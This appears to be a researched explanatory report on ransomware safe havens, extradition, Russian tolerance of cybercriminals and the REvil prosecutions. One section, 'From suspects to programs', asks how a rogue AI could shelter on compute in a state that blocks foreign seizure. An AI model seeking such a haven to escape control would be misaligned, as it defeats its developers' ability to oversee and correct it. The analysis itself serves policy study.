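# Safe havens for ransomware suspects, arrests abroad, and whether foreign compute could shelter a rogue AI

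## Background: ransomware, extradition and safe havens

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts the files on a victim's computers so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. Most groups now also copy the files first and threaten to publish them. *IOCTA 2026* (Europol, 2026), the EU police agency's assessment of online crime, counts more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025. It also reports that many victims now pay mainly to prevent a leak, since companies are better prepared to lose data than to see it published. *Russian man accused of being connected to multimillion-dollar ransomware gang is extradited* (Lyngaas, 2024) cites figures from the crypto-tracking firm Chainalysis showing that victims paid $1.1 billion in ransoms in 2023, a record at the time.

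Few people who collect ransoms ever stand trial. *The Kremlin is providing a safe harbor for ransomware* (Bajak, 2021) cited a 2018 estimate by the think tank Third Way that the odds of successfully prosecuting whoever carried out a cyberattack on a US target were no better than three in a thousand. That figure is old and covers all cyberattacks, so it is only a rough guide. One reason prosecutions are rare is that many suspects live in states, Russia above all, that neither hand them over nor put them on trial.

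### How ransomware groups divide the work

One person rarely carries out a whole ransomware attack. Developers write the software, and administrators run a platform around it, which may include a site for publishing stolen data and a service for negotiating with victims. Affiliates, criminals who carry out attacks with a group's software for a share of the ransom, do much of the breaking-in. At Qilin, a dominant group of 2025 whose core appears to be in Russia, the affiliate keeps 80 to 85 per cent, according to Europol. Some affiliates buy access to a network from a broker who has already found a way in. Launderers, who often run a separate business with many customers, then turn the cryptocurrency into money that the criminals can spend. Eurojust's *Cryptocurrency money laundering site shut down thanks to coordinated investigation* (2026) describes one such service, AudiA6, which investigators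 suspect of laundering more than €336 million between 2022 and 2025.

Europol also describes closed groups, such as Cl0p and Play, whose members have probably known each other for years, write their own malware and carry out the attacks themselves. In groups that divide the work, though, an arrest removes only one part of the business. An affiliate whose administrator goes to prison can join another brand, and Europol sees the same affiliates and administrators working across several brands.

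None of the people involved in a ransomware attack needs to be near the victim. The attacker gets in with a deceptive email, a stolen password or a flaw in software exposed to the internet, then negotiates online and takes payment in cryptocurrency. A ransomware affiliate can do all of this from a flat in another country, where the police of the victim's country have no power.

### Why police need another state's consent

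The classic statement of that limit comes from a case about a shipping accident. In August 1926, the French steamer Lotus collided on the high seas with the Turkish collier Boz-Kourt, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities asked its officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, to come ashore and give evidence, then arrested him. France objected that only French courts could try him.

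The Permanent Court of International Justice, a forerunner of the International Court of Justice, decided the dispute in 1927. It held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless international law permits it, but has wide freedom to try people in its own courts for what they did elsewhere. The judges found nothing to stop Turkey from trying a man whose act had taken effect on a Turkish ship.

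Ransomware fits this distinction closely. The United States may charge a man who has never set foot there if he scrambled the files of a US hospital, but the FBI may not arrest him in his own country without his government's consent. Turkey could arrest Demons because he had come ashore. Similarly, foreign police can arrest a ransomware suspect once he enters their country or one that will help them.

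The rule protects states more than suspects. In *United States v. Alvarez-Machain* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that an American court may try a defendant even if US agents had him abducted from abroad. *International Extradition And Related Matters*, a chapter of the Justice Department's manual for prosecutors, acknowledges that the decision caused concern about other countries' sovereignty. Prosecutors therefore need the department's approval before they attempt anything similar, and they ordinarily ask the other government for the suspect instead.

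### Extradition and the tools around it

Extradition is the process by which one state surrenders a person to another for trial or punishment. The United States has extradition treaties with more than 100 countries, according to the State Department's *The Consular Role in International Extradition* (2025). A prosecutor starts a US request by assembling the charges, the evidence and proof of the suspect's identity. The Justice Department and then the State Department review the file, and a US embassy delivers it with a diplomatic note. In most cases a court in the receiving country then holds a hearing to decide whether the request meets the conditions of the treaty and of local law, not whether the suspect is guilty. If the request meets them, that country's government hands the suspect to US escorts, usually marshals. The Justice Department warns its prosecutors that few defences work but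 that appeals and delays are common.

American officials call the person a fugitive throughout, even if he never fled. The term fits a ransomware suspect poorly, because he may have been at home the whole time.

Modern extradition treaties cover conduct that is a crime in both countries and is generally punishable by at least a year in prison in each. Older treaties list the offences instead, and lists written before the internet do not include computer intrusion. The receiving state may generally try a suspect only for the offences for which he was extradited. A state may also refuse extradition on grounds set out in the treaty, for example because the offence is political or too old to prosecute, or because its own courts have already convicted or acquitted the suspect for the same conduct.

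In ransomware cases, the most important ground for refusing extradition is citizenship. Under the rule of non-extradition of nationals, a state does not surrender its own citizens to foreign courts. Some older US treaties include this rule, but the State Department says the United States no longer negotiates new treaties with partners that will not commit to extraditing their nationals. The home state can still try the suspect itself, and some treaties contain a prosecute-or-extradite rule, which requires a state to bring a suspect before its own courts if it refuses to surrender him. The State Department cites the 1970 convention on aircraft hijacking and the 1988 United Nations convention on drug trafficking as examples.

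This paperwork is slow. Translation alone can take three weeks, so a suspect on a ten-day holiday would be home before the file arrived. States can therefore request provisional arrest, which is urgent detention before the full extradition papers arrive. The State Department's *Extradition of Fugitives from the United States* (2025), which covers foreign governments' requests to the United States, lists a short stay in the country as one reason for treating a case as urgent. After the arrest, the State Department puts the usual deadline for the full request at 40 to 60 days, while the Justice Department gives a range of 30 days to three months, depending on the treaty. If the papers come late, the suspect may be released. Some countries also grant bail in the meantime.

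To make a provisional arrest, police need to know where the suspect is. When they don't, they can ask for a red notice, an Interpol circular asking police worldwide to locate and provisionally arrest a wanted person. The notice is based on a warrant or court order from the country seeking the suspect, but is not itself a warrant. Interpol's *Red Notices* states that the organisation cannot compel any police force to act on one. Each member country decides what legal weight to give a red notice, and many, though not the United States, will arrest someone on the notice alone.

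The Justice Department's *Interpol Red Notices*, an archived guide for prosecutors, explains how a notice leads to an arrest. National police forces put the name on their lookout lists. When police come across the person, Interpol alerts the country that wants him, and that country asks for his provisional arrest or sends a full extradition request. This can happen years after the notice went out, and the prosecutor's office must still produce the papers on time, even if everyone who knew the case has left.

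A suspect who knows he faces charges abroad may stay at home. American prosecutors can therefore ask for a sealed indictment, a criminal charge kept secret, usually until the suspect is in custody. Under the U.S. Code's *Rules of Criminal Procedure* (2023), once a magistrate judge orders the seal, nobody may reveal that the indictment exists except as needed to issue or carry out a warrant or summons. In a case summarised in Punch and Jurists' *U.S. v. Balsam* (2000), a federal appeals court explained that indictments are sealed because defendants who learn of them may elude arrest.

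A red notice works better the more police officers see it, but wider circulation makes it harder to keep secret. According to the Justice Department's manual, prosecutors can reduce this problem by having a notice sent only to the countries where they expect the suspect to travel.

A case from 2026 shows most of these tools in use. In April, Finnish authorities arrested Peter Stokes, a 19-year-old whom US prosecutors accuse of belonging to the hacking group Scattered Spider. The Finnish authorities acted on a red notice, according to the Justice Department's *Alleged Member of Criminal Cyber Hacking Group “Scattered Spider” Arrested in Finland*. Finland extradited him to the United States, and the charges became public only after he arrived. Prosecutors filed them in a criminal complaint, a preliminary charge that, unlike an indictment, does not need a grand jury. The complaint alleges that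 Stokes and others broke into a luxury jeweller's network and demanded about $8 million, which the jeweller did not pay. Stokes holds US and Estonian citizenship, so a rule against surrendering Finnish nationals could not have helped him.

A single ransomware group may have victims in dozens of countries, and under the Lotus judgment each of those countries may bring its own charges. When one state seeks the extradition of a detained suspect, a second state may therefore request him too. This second request is called a competing request, and the suspect's own government can make one.

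### What makes a state a safe haven

A safe haven is a state that neither hands a suspect over to foreign courts nor seriously prosecutes the suspect itself.

A ransomware suspect is safe in his home country only if its government refuses to extradite him and also leaves him alone. Suppose a programmer, Viktor, lives in the country of his birth and runs a ransomware platform that has shut down hospitals in the United States. If his country never extradites its citizens but does enforce its own computer-crime laws, American prosecutors can send their evidence to prosecutors there, and a local court can imprison him. If the local police ignore crimes against foreigners but the government honours extradition requests, even for its own citizens, he can live undisturbed until the United States requests his extradition, and is then handed over.

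The word "seriously" in the definition matters because a government under foreign pressure might try Viktor for some minor part of what he did and let him go with a suspended sentence. It would then have prosecuted him on paper. The trial might even strengthen his position, because many treaties allow a state to refuse extradition when its own courts have already dealt with the same conduct.

The lack of an extradition treaty does not create a haven by itself either. The FBI habitually waits for suspects to leave Russia, which Lyngaas explains by the lack of a treaty between the two countries. That is part of the explanation, but some governments extradite without a treaty, and many can deport a foreigner they do not want. Without a treaty, a government has no obligation to extradite, but it can choose to do so unless its own law forbids it, as a rule against extraditing nationals does. A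 foreigner hiding in a haven is therefore less secure than a citizen.

The other state can still ask for a trial in the suspect's own country. The Justice Department lists this among the alternatives to extradition, but without enthusiasm. Such cases take a lot of time and money, and some countries try their citizens for only a short list of crimes committed abroad. Asking can also weaken American efforts to persuade the country to give up its rule against extraditing nationals.

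Viktor is protected only while he stays in his country and his government's attitude doesn't change. A third country that he visits has no reason to share that attitude. According to Europol, some hackers work for states in exchange for protection from prosecution, while others do so under coercion or without knowing whom they are serving.

### From suspects to programs

Criminals have already thought about sheltering machines as well as people. In early 2021, members of a Russian-language dark-web forum turned on a ransomware seller known as "Bugatti", whose gang had been caught in a joint operation by US authorities and Europol. Bajak, who obtained the conversation from the security firm Advanced Intelligence, reports that one long-standing member was angriest that Western authorities had seized servers Bugatti could have kept in Russia. "Mother Russia will help," the member wrote. The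 anonymous post shows only what one criminal believed, but the legal point behind it is sound. The limit set out in the Lotus judgment covers every exercise of state power, so police may not seize a server in a foreign data centre, just as they may not arrest its owner there.

The same limit would apply if the server were running a rogue AI, an AI system that acts outside anyone's control and against its developers' intentions. Such a system consists of its weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained AI model, which anyone with access can copy. To do anything, it also needs compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems. Its host state would be the state where those computers are located, just as Viktor's is the state where he lives. Extradition would not apply to it, because extradition transfers people, not programs, from one court's jurisdiction to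 another's. Viktor needs little from his government except that it refuse to extradite him and that its prosecutors not pursue him. What would a state have to provide to be a haven for a program?

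## How Russia shields cybercriminals from foreign courts

### What Russian law forbids and what it allows

Russia's constitution prohibits the extradition of Russian citizens. Under Article 61, a citizen "may not be deported out of the Russian Federation or extradited to another state", according to the English translation of the *Constitution of the Russian Federation* on the Russian Supreme Court's website. The government therefore cannot use deportation to get around the ban on extradition. Under Article 62, holding a second citizenship does not reduce a citizen's rights, so a Russian who is also an American citizen has the same protection. The translation gives the text as it stood in 2014, but the 2020 constitutional revision did not change Article 61, which is in a chapter that parliament cannot amend by itself.

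Ordinary legislation repeats the rule. Article 13 of the Criminal Code exempts Russian citizens from extradition for crimes committed abroad, and Article 464 of the Criminal Procedure Code lists Russian citizenship first among the grounds that bar extradition. Both articles appear in the University of Nottingham's *Extradition*, a collection of translated laws.

The lack of an extradition treaty with the United States makes little difference to Russian citizens. Treaties override ordinary Russian statutes but not the constitution, and a treaty that required Russia to extradite its citizens would conflict with Article 61.

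The lack of a treaty matters more for foreigners in Russia, because Article 61 does not protect them. Under Article 462 of the Criminal Procedure Code, Russia may extradite a foreigner or stateless person either under a treaty or on the basis of reciprocity, which means it expects the other state to do the same in a similar case. The Prosecutor General or his deputy decides each request, and the suspect has ten days to appeal to a court.

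Russia could lawfully send a Moldovan ransomware affiliate from Moscow to the United States, but Washington would struggle to offer reciprocity because American law, with narrow exceptions, allows the government to surrender people only under a treaty. Russia could also refuse under Article 464 if the suspect committed the act on Russian territory, as an affiliate who worked from a Moscow flat arguably did.

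None of these rules prevents a trial in Russia. According to the University of Nottingham's *Jurisdiction*, Article 11 of the Criminal Code applies to anyone who commits a crime on Russian territory. Article 12 covers citizens who commit crimes abroad, if the conduct is also a crime in the other country and no foreign court has already convicted them. The code punishes unauthorised access to computers and the creation of malware. If Viktor, the programmer whose ransomware platform shut down American hospitals, were Russian, the fact that all his victims were American would not be a defence in a Moscow court.

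### Other states with the same rule

Many states refuse to surrender their own citizens. When a member of the House of Lords asked the British government about Russia's new Article 61 in 1995, the minister, Baroness Chalker, replied that many of Britain's EU partners had similar provisions in their constitutions (Hansard, 1995). EU members have since agreed to surrender their nationals to one another, but several still refuse requests from other countries.

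Ukraine is the most useful comparison because it has the same rule as Russia and shared the same criminal underground. *Arrest and Sentencing Disparities Across Russian-Speaking Threat Actors* (Lypko, 2026), a study for the security firm Flare, describes how Ukraine once tolerated hackers who attacked foreigners, much as Russia did, but began to abandon that policy in 2014 and has done so more decisively since 2022. In July 2025, Ukraine's security service and French police arrested the alleged administrator of XSS, a forum where ransomware groups advertised for affiliates. Lypko thinks the authorities could probably have identified him years earlier, and attributes the arrest to a shift in Ukrainian priorities. His data, which go back to 2000, include 36 joint operations between Ukraine and Western agencies, 19 of them after 2022.

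Ukraine's rule against extraditing its nationals stayed the same throughout, so it can't explain why Ukraine now arrests people it used to leave alone, or why Russia still leaves many of them alone.

Ukraine differs less from Russia than it first appears. Only seven of 36 arrests of Ukrainians in Western cases took place in Ukraine. *Lawless cyberspace* (Rodeheffer, 2025), a study for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, reports that tens of thousands of scammers in Ukraine focus on defrauding Russian citizens. Those victims presumably get little help from Kyiv, as American ransomware victims get little from Moscow.

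### Treaties that would require a trial at home

Two international conventions on cybercrime contain a prosecute-or-extradite rule. The older is the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime (the Budapest Convention). If a state refuses to extradite someone solely because he is its citizen, Article 24 requires it to submit the case to its own prosecutors if the requesting state asks, and to report the outcome. The prosecutors must treat the case like any comparable offence under their own law, so they do not have to bring charges if they would not do so in a similar domestic case.

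The Budapest Convention had 82 parties on 2 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Russia never joined, although it belonged to the Council of Europe from 1996 to 2022. It mainly objected to a provision that lets investigators in one member state obtain data stored in another without asking that state's government, if whoever lawfully controls the data consents.

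Russia instead promoted a treaty at the United Nations. The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and its extradition article contains a very similar duty. Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime* reported 72 signatures when the treaty opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. Signing does not bind a state to the treaty's duties, and the convention takes effect only 90 days after the 40th state ratifies it.

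In late 2026 the convention still appears to be far from that number of ratifications. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* shows that India, Kuwait, Norway and San Marino signed on 25 September 2026, but ratifications have been much slower. An encyclopedia article, also titled *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, listed only one by March 2026, from Qatar. Azerbaijan ratified in April, but the Dutch Treaty Database gives no date for the convention to take effect there.

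The United States did not sign the UN cybercrime convention in Hanoi. The State Department told The Record, a news site that covers cybercrime, that it was still reviewing the treaty. Russia has not joined the Budapest Convention, so the two countries share no cybercrime treaty. Even if they did, Russian prosecutors would decide whether the American evidence justified a trial.

### Links between criminals and the security services

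Russian officials are thus free to prosecute ransomware suspects, but they seldom do so seriously. *Dark Covenant* (2021), a report by Recorded Future, an American company that sells information about hackers and their methods, attributes this to ties between criminals and the state. It divides these ties into three kinds: direct associations, indirect affiliations and tacit agreement.

A direct association is an identifiable link between a criminal and a state body. One example is Dmitry Dokuchaev, a hacker who, according to Recorded Future, came to the attention of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, by dealing in stolen payment cards. The FSB reportedly recruited him under threat of prosecution, and he became a major there. In 2017 US prosecutors charged him over the 2014 theft of Yahoo users' data. Another is Maksim Yakubets, a leader of the ransomware group Evil Corp. The US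 Treasury said he was working for the FSB in 2017 and was obtaining a licence in 2018 to handle classified information.

In an indirect affiliation, the state appears to use a criminal's tools or people, but nobody has found a direct link between them. Evgeniy Bogachev ran GameOver Zeus, a network of 500,000 to one million infected computers, to steal banking passwords. Somebody also searched infected machines in the United States for documents containing "top secret" or "Department of Defense", which a bank thief would have little use for.

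In a tacit agreement, criminals do something that suits the Kremlin and the Kremlin ignores their crimes, without any contact between the two sides. This is the hardest of the claims to test. Recorded Future treats the lack of serious punishment as a sign of tolerance or approval, arguing that Russia's surveillance is good enough for the authorities to find these groups and shut them down. But police forces everywhere leave crimes unsolved because they lack staff or interest. Sergei Mikhailov, then deputy head of the FSB's information security centre, told a Recorded Future source in the early 2010s that the FSB did not have enough technical experts.

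Better evidence comes from cases in which American investigators gave the FSB a suspect's name. In 2009 agents of the FBI and the US Secret Service travelled to Moscow and told the FSB what they knew about Roman Seleznev, a major dealer in stolen card data whose father sat in the Russian parliament. A month later Seleznev announced his retirement and deleted his profiles on criminal forums, then resumed business under new names. US prosecutors believed that the FSB had probably warned him. Milan Patel, a former chief technology officer of the FBI's cyber division, said "we basically helped the FSB identify talent," recalling suspects who vanished after a tip-off and later turned up working for the Russian government.

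Contact with American investigators became dangerous for Russian officials. Mikhailov had told the same source that some people in the Kremlin disapproved of it. Prosecutors later accused him of passing classified information to the FBI about Pavel Vrublevsky, a payments entrepreneur he had helped convict. In 2019 a closed court sentenced Mikhailov to 22 years in prison, which gave other officers reason to hesitate before answering American requests.

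### Sparing victims in Russia and its neighbours

Russian-speaking criminals have long followed an unwritten rule against attacking targets in Russia and the other members of the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a loose association of former Soviet republics. Malware authors build the rule into their code. Before doing any damage, the program checks the computer's keyboard layouts and stops if it finds one such as Russian. Forum administrators also ban attacks on these countries. According to Lypko, leaked chats show that members of the ransomware group Conti obeyed the rule.

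Groups that attack victims inside Russia take a much greater risk. In 2016, Russian police arrested Konstantin Kozlovsky, the leader of Lurk, a gang that mainly attacked Russian victims. He has since claimed that he worked for the FSB under Dokuchaev's direction, but nobody has confirmed this.

The rule alone does not prove that criminals have a bargain with the state. Police in any country respond first to crimes reported locally, so a hacker who attacks only foreigners leaves his local police without a complainant. That would be wise even if he had no contact with intelligence officers. Official protection goes further, because it covers a suspect after a foreign government has supplied his name and the evidence.

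Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025) found that some ransomware groups have recently widened the exemption to cover countries in BRICS, a bloc of large emerging economies that includes Russia, China and India. Recorded Future thinks the groups want to avoid embarrassing Moscow in front of friendly governments. Many criminals appear to ignore the new rule, since the same report ranks India seventh among the world's most targeted countries in 2024, with 100 victims named on ransomware groups' websites.

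### Conti, Cryptex and the "managed market"

Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* revises the 2021 picture, describing Russia as a "managed market" in which officials choose whom to protect according to the state's interests and occasionally punish someone as a warning to others. The report bases this on events after May 2024, when Western police began Operation Endgame, a campaign against the malware and money services that ransomware groups depend on. Russian police made several arrests of their own in the following months. The report contrasts what happened to two of the campaign's targets, Conti and the cryptocurrency exchange Cryptex.

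Conti grew out of an older gang called Trickbot. On 25 February 2022, the day after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, Conti declared its support for the Russian government in a statement that Recorded Future (2023) reproduced. In May 2025 German police announced that four more Trickbot members had been added to the EU's most wanted list, including Vitalii Kovalev, whom German authorities identify as Conti's leader. As of its October 2025 report, Recorded Future had seen no Russian police action against any of them.

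Recorded Future believes that politicians and security officials protect the group. Its evidence comes largely from leaked chats between criminals. In one, a developer of other malware claims that Trickbot's leader has links to the FSB. In others, a senior member nicknamed "Professor" refers to contacts in Russia's foreign intelligence service who want information about COVID-19. Recorded Future cannot tell whether he was their informant or was bribing them. It also reports that a member of parliament flew to Dubai with Conti members on private planes, and infers that he protected them, but its source for the flights is one unnamed researcher.

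Private chats are better evidence than public boasts because the writers did not expect outsiders to read them, but a criminal may still exaggerate his connections to calm nervous colleagues. Recorded Future claims "direct, tasking-level coordination" in its key findings, yet its detailed discussion describes as anecdotal the evidence that Conti received tasks from intelligence officials. Russian police have also detained some of the group's members. Russian media reported the arrest of one Trickbot member in July 2024, and a member of Conti spent some time in custody that September. Recorded Future regards such episodes as harassment or a show for foreign governments. It also concedes that there were probably other, unpublicized arrests, which would weaken the case that Conti is safe.

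Cryptex belonged to Sergei Ivanov, who also ran two payment services, UAPS and PM2BTC. The US government alleges that the three businesses laundered more than a billion dollars in criminal proceeds. In September 2024 American and European authorities seized their servers and cryptocurrency, and the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Ivanov and Cryptex. About a week later Russia's Investigative Committee, which handles major criminal cases, announced that it had opened its own investigation, detained nearly 100 people and seized roubles worth $16 million. Ivanov was still in pre-trial detention that December.

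The evidence that Russia acted against Cryptex is much stronger than the evidence that it protects Conti, because the Russian authorities announced the arrests themselves. Their motive is less clear. Recorded Future argues that Conti supplied the state with intelligence while Ivanov supplied only money, so Moscow could give him up when foreign pressure grew. It adds that investigators must have been watching him for some time, since they could hardly have prepared raids on that scale in a week. That is plausible, but they would also have been watching him if this was a genuine investigation that the American sanctions hurried along. Another possible explanation the firm mentions is that a different agency was in charge. Some Conti members believed that the intelligence services sympathised with them and that the ordinary police sided with the Americans.

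Two cases are too few to decide between these explanations. The managed-market theory is also hard to disprove, because its supporters can say that any group Moscow leaves alone is useful and any group whose members it arrests had become expendable. A fair test would rate each group's usefulness before anyone knew how the police had treated it.

The case of Aeza, a Russian hosting company, suggests that being useful to the state is not enough to protect suspects whose activities harm Russians. Aeza had hosted part of a pro-Kremlin disinformation campaign and had its headquarters in a building that once belonged to the Wagner mercenary company. Russian police still arrested its chief executive and a co-founder in April 2025 because it had allegedly hosted an online drug market that served Russians.

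Recorded Future and Flare sell threat intelligence, and their reports help to advertise it. Customers have more reason to buy it if the Russian underground seems dangerous and hard to understand. Outsiders also cannot fully check claims based on a firm's private sources or its own collection of forum posts. Rodeheffer, whose publisher is not a security company, also describes cybercriminals working alongside the state since the invasion of Ukraine. His study gives the general picture some independent support, but it draws partly on private-sector research and does not establish who protects Conti.

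### What Russia's cybercrime convictions show

Russian courts regularly convict hackers. Lypko counts 2,490 convictions between 2014 and 2025 under the computer-crime articles of the Russian criminal code, and 735 under the equivalent Ukrainian articles. Both figures are minimums because they exclude the many online thefts that courts treat as ordinary fraud. Convictions rose in both countries, although Lypko warns that part of the increase reflects more activity moving online.

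These totals are little help in judging whether a country is a haven. Before the full-scale invasion, Russia had roughly 145 million people and Ukraine roughly 42 million, so each country has produced about 17 convictions per million inhabitants. By that measure Russia is as strict as Ukraine, and finding a difference requires knowing whom the defendants had harmed.

The conviction figures do not show whether victims were domestic or foreign, so Lypko uses a separate collection of arrests reported in the press. In Russia, about 70 per cent of these arrests involved domestic victims, while in Ukraine and the rest of the former Soviet Union about 80 per cent involved international ones. The share of domestic victims is probably higher than 70 per cent among the 2,490 convictions. Journalists tend to report large or unusual cases, whereas a routine conviction more often begins with a complaint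 from someone nearby.

Among the cases in Lypko's data that reached sentencing, the median sentence is about 6.8 years in Russia and roughly four in the United States. Recorded Future, by contrast, describes Russian courts as lenient towards hackers, but the two firms are largely describing different defendants. According to Lypko, Russia keeps its heaviest sentences for offences it regards as attacks on the state or on domestic order, and tries some of the operators wanted abroad on narrow charges that carry very little punishment. Mikhail Matveev, a ransomware affiliate for whom the FBI offers $10 million, received 18 months of restricted freedom rather than prison. The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025) reported that four members of the REvil group were released after being convicted of card fraud.

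The convictions show that Russia does not ignore cybercrime, but it may still seldom impose serious punishment on people who extort foreigners. Moscow has, however, sometimes acted on Western complaints. Lypko finds 27 cases of apparent Russian cooperation with the West, 18 of them from early 2022, just before the invasion of Ukraine.

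## When Russia has cooperated: the REvil arrests and what followed

### Russian police and the Citibank theft

In the summer of 1994, Vladimir Levin, a systems administrator at a software company in St Petersburg, got into the system that Citibank's corporate customers used to wire money. The Los Angeles Times (1995), citing an FBI agent's court papers, reported about 40 transfers worth more than $10 million to accounts in seven countries. The bank recovered nearly all the money.

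Russia's constitution already banned the extradition of citizens, but Russian police helped the FBI anyway. According to Zero Day's *When Russia Helped the U.S. Nab Cybercriminals*, the police seized computers the thieves had used and let American agents copy one. Steven Garfinkel, a former FBI agent who worked on the case, called what the agents found on it the key to the investigation. In March 1995 British police arrested Levin at a London airport on his way to a computer fair in Rotterdam, and Britain later extradited him. VICE's *Russian Hackers Have Been Robbing US Banks for a Long Time* reports that he pleaded guilty in January 1998 and was sentenced to three years in prison.

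Accounts differ on why Levin was in London. VICE writes that someone persuaded him to go, and the FBI's history of the case also describes a lure. Garfinkel told Zero Day that Russian police had tipped off the FBI about Levin's travel plans, but he was speaking about 26 years later and may have misremembered. If he is right, the Russian police found a lawful way around the ban on extradition by telling the FBI where Levin was going.

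Each side had something to gain from helping the other. In July 1994 the FBI's director signed a cooperation agreement with Russia's interior minister, who had proposed it two years earlier. The FBI then helped Russia pursue $180 million in stolen gold and gems that had ended up in the United States. By 1998 Russian authorities had helped with about 660 leads in American investigations.

Russian help had a limit even in the late 1990s, when the interior ministry worked with the FBI to trace Moonlight Maze, a long series of break-ins to US military and government networks. William Kinane, then an FBI attaché in Moscow, told Zero Day that the Russian police followed the trail to groups that were fronts for the FSB, and that his contact at the ministry then said he could do nothing more.

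US-Russian relations worsened in the 2010s over American sanctions on Russian officials, Russia's granting of asylum to the intelligence leaker Edward Snowden, and its annexation of Crimea. Luke Dembosky, a former US Justice Department official, says cooperation did not decline steadily. The two governments worked together on security for the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, for example, when relations were already tense.

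### From Putin's offer to the FSB raids

In May 2021 a ransomware attack shut down Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel supplier, and caused shortages on the US East Coast. A few weeks later another attack hit the meat producer JBS. Ransomware therefore became a main subject of the summit Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin had planned for 16 June in Geneva.

Days before the summit, Putin told Russian state television that Russia would hand over cybercriminals if the United States did the same. Data Center Knowledge reports that Biden called this a potentially good sign of progress. It also reports that Putin answered "Never. Never." in 2018 when an American interviewer asked about extraditing Russians accused of election hacking.

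Russia's constitution forbids Putin to hand over Russian citizens on those terms, as The Moscow Times' *Russia Ready to Exchange Cyber Criminals With U.S., Putin Says* (2021) pointed out. His offer committed him to very little, since he could expect Washington to reject the condition.

According to *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy* (2024), by the Russian think tank PIR Center, Biden asked Putin at the summit to act against ransomware criminals and gave him a list of 16 sectors, such as energy, that hackers should leave alone. The two presidents also agreed to expert talks, led by Oleg Khramov, deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, and Anne Neuberger, Biden's deputy national security adviser for cyber issues.

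The Russian analyst Oleg Shakirov writes in *Mutual Warning* that the group had met online four times by mid-July. The Americans wanted arrests, while the Russians wanted broader talks that would also cover attacks on military command systems. US intelligence agencies had to agree on what to reveal about a suspect before the Americans could pass it on, and Russian investigators complained that they did not get everything they needed. Khramov suspected that the White House mainly wanted to tell Americans it had forced Russia to act.

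By September the two governments had nevertheless resumed work under their 1999 mutual legal assistance treaty, which covers the exchange of evidence but not extradition. PIR Center writes that American material helped Russia begin to act against Evil Corp, Trickbot and REvil. In October Neuberger said publicly that the United States had given Russia specific information and was waiting for results, according to TASS's *US shares specific data on cybercrime with Russia, awaits its actions*.

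The REvil group attacked JBS and, in July 2021, Kaseya, whose software many other firms used to manage their computers. Krebs on Security (2022), a site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, reports that investigators from several countries had already hacked into the group's operations and forced it offline.

On 14 January 2022 the FSB announced that it had broken up REvil at the request of the United States. Officers had searched 25 addresses in and around Moscow and St Petersburg and in Lipetsk, and detained 14 people. Interfax's *FSB says it busted REvil cybergang at U.S. request* reports that they seized 426 million roubles, partly in cryptocurrency, plus $600,000, €500,000 and 20 luxury cars.

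The US government welcomed the arrests the same day. In the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Cybersecurity* (2022), an unnamed official told reporters that one of the detainees was responsible for the Colonial Pipeline attack. The official expected Russia to try the suspects. The official did not think the arrests were connected to the crisis over Ukraine but declined to speak for the Kremlin on its motives.

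Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later. In April, Khramov said that Washington had withdrawn from the talks and closed the channel, TASS reported in *US unilaterally shuts down communication channel with Russia on cybersecurity*. A State Department spokesperson quoted in Adlam's *The US won’t cooperate with Russia on ransomware anymore* said the channel was no longer active because of the war.

### What the courts punished

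The detainees stayed in custody after the channel ended. By the autumn of 2022, Russian courts had extended their detention three times, according to Shakirov. Eight of the 14 eventually stood trial.

The St Petersburg Garrison Military Court sentenced four of them in October 2024. *Four members of REvil sentenced by Russian court*, by the blogger Dissent (2024), reproduces a translated report on the sentences from the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Artem Zayets received four and a half years, Aleksey Malozemov five, Ruslan Khansvyarov five and a half and Daniil Puzyrevsky six. The court convicted all four, none of whom had confessed, of illegal dealings in means of payment under Article 187 of the Criminal Code. It also convicted Khansvyarov and Puzyrevsky of using and distributing malware.

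The other four, Andrei Bessonov, Mikhail Golovachuk, Roman Muromsky and Dmitry Korotaev, pleaded guilty. On 23 June 2025 the Dzerzhinsky District Court in St Petersburg sentenced each of them to five years and released them at once. It also confiscated two BMWs, 51.8 million roubles and $497,000 from Bessonov, and a Mercedes from Korotaev, according to The Record.

They could leave because Russian law generally counts a day in pre-trial detention as a day and a half in an ordinary penal colony. The men had spent about three years and five months in custody, which counted as slightly more than five years. Under the same rule, Zayets had only a few months left to serve when the military court sentenced him. The difference between the two groups was therefore smaller than it seemed from headlines about prison for one and freedom for the other.

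The court reports contradict Recorded Future, which describes the REvil sentences as suspended and cites them as evidence of Russian leniency. More than three years in a Russian detention centre is a real punishment, although a US court gave another REvil affiliate, Yaroslav Vasinskyi, 13 years.

The more serious doubt is that none of the eight men was convicted of extortion, or of anything to do with Kaseya, JBS or Colonial Pipeline. The case was about stolen payment cards. Red Hot Cyber, an Italian security site, reports that investigators identified two alleged victims, both American women, but could not find either of them. They also failed to establish where the seized cash had come from.

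CyberScoop's *Russian court releases several REvil ransomware gang members* attributes the narrow charges to the breakdown in relations, which left Russian prosecutors without American help on the attacks against foreign companies. That is probably part of the reason, because a prosecutor in St Petersburg would need records and witnesses from the victims to prove an attack on a company in Florida.

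But the war cannot explain why prosecutors began with narrow charges, because they did so in January 2022, when the channel was still open. The FSB mentioned encryption and ransom only when summarising the American request. According to Interfax, the FSB's own findings were that the suspects had written malware, stolen from foreigners' bank accounts and bought expensive goods online. The only charge it announced was the payment offence under Article 187. Prosecutors may have chosen that charge because they could prove it quickly, planning to add others later.

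### Why Russia made the arrests

U.S. and Russian officials have both presented the arrests as real cooperation. The White House credited Biden's diplomacy, and Khramov still credits the expert group with eliminating REvil. Cooperation explains how the FSB obtained American evidence, and the renewed use of the 1999 treaty supports this account. Both governments also had an interest in presenting the arrests this way, because Biden could point to a result from Geneva and Khramov could blame Washington for the end of the talks.

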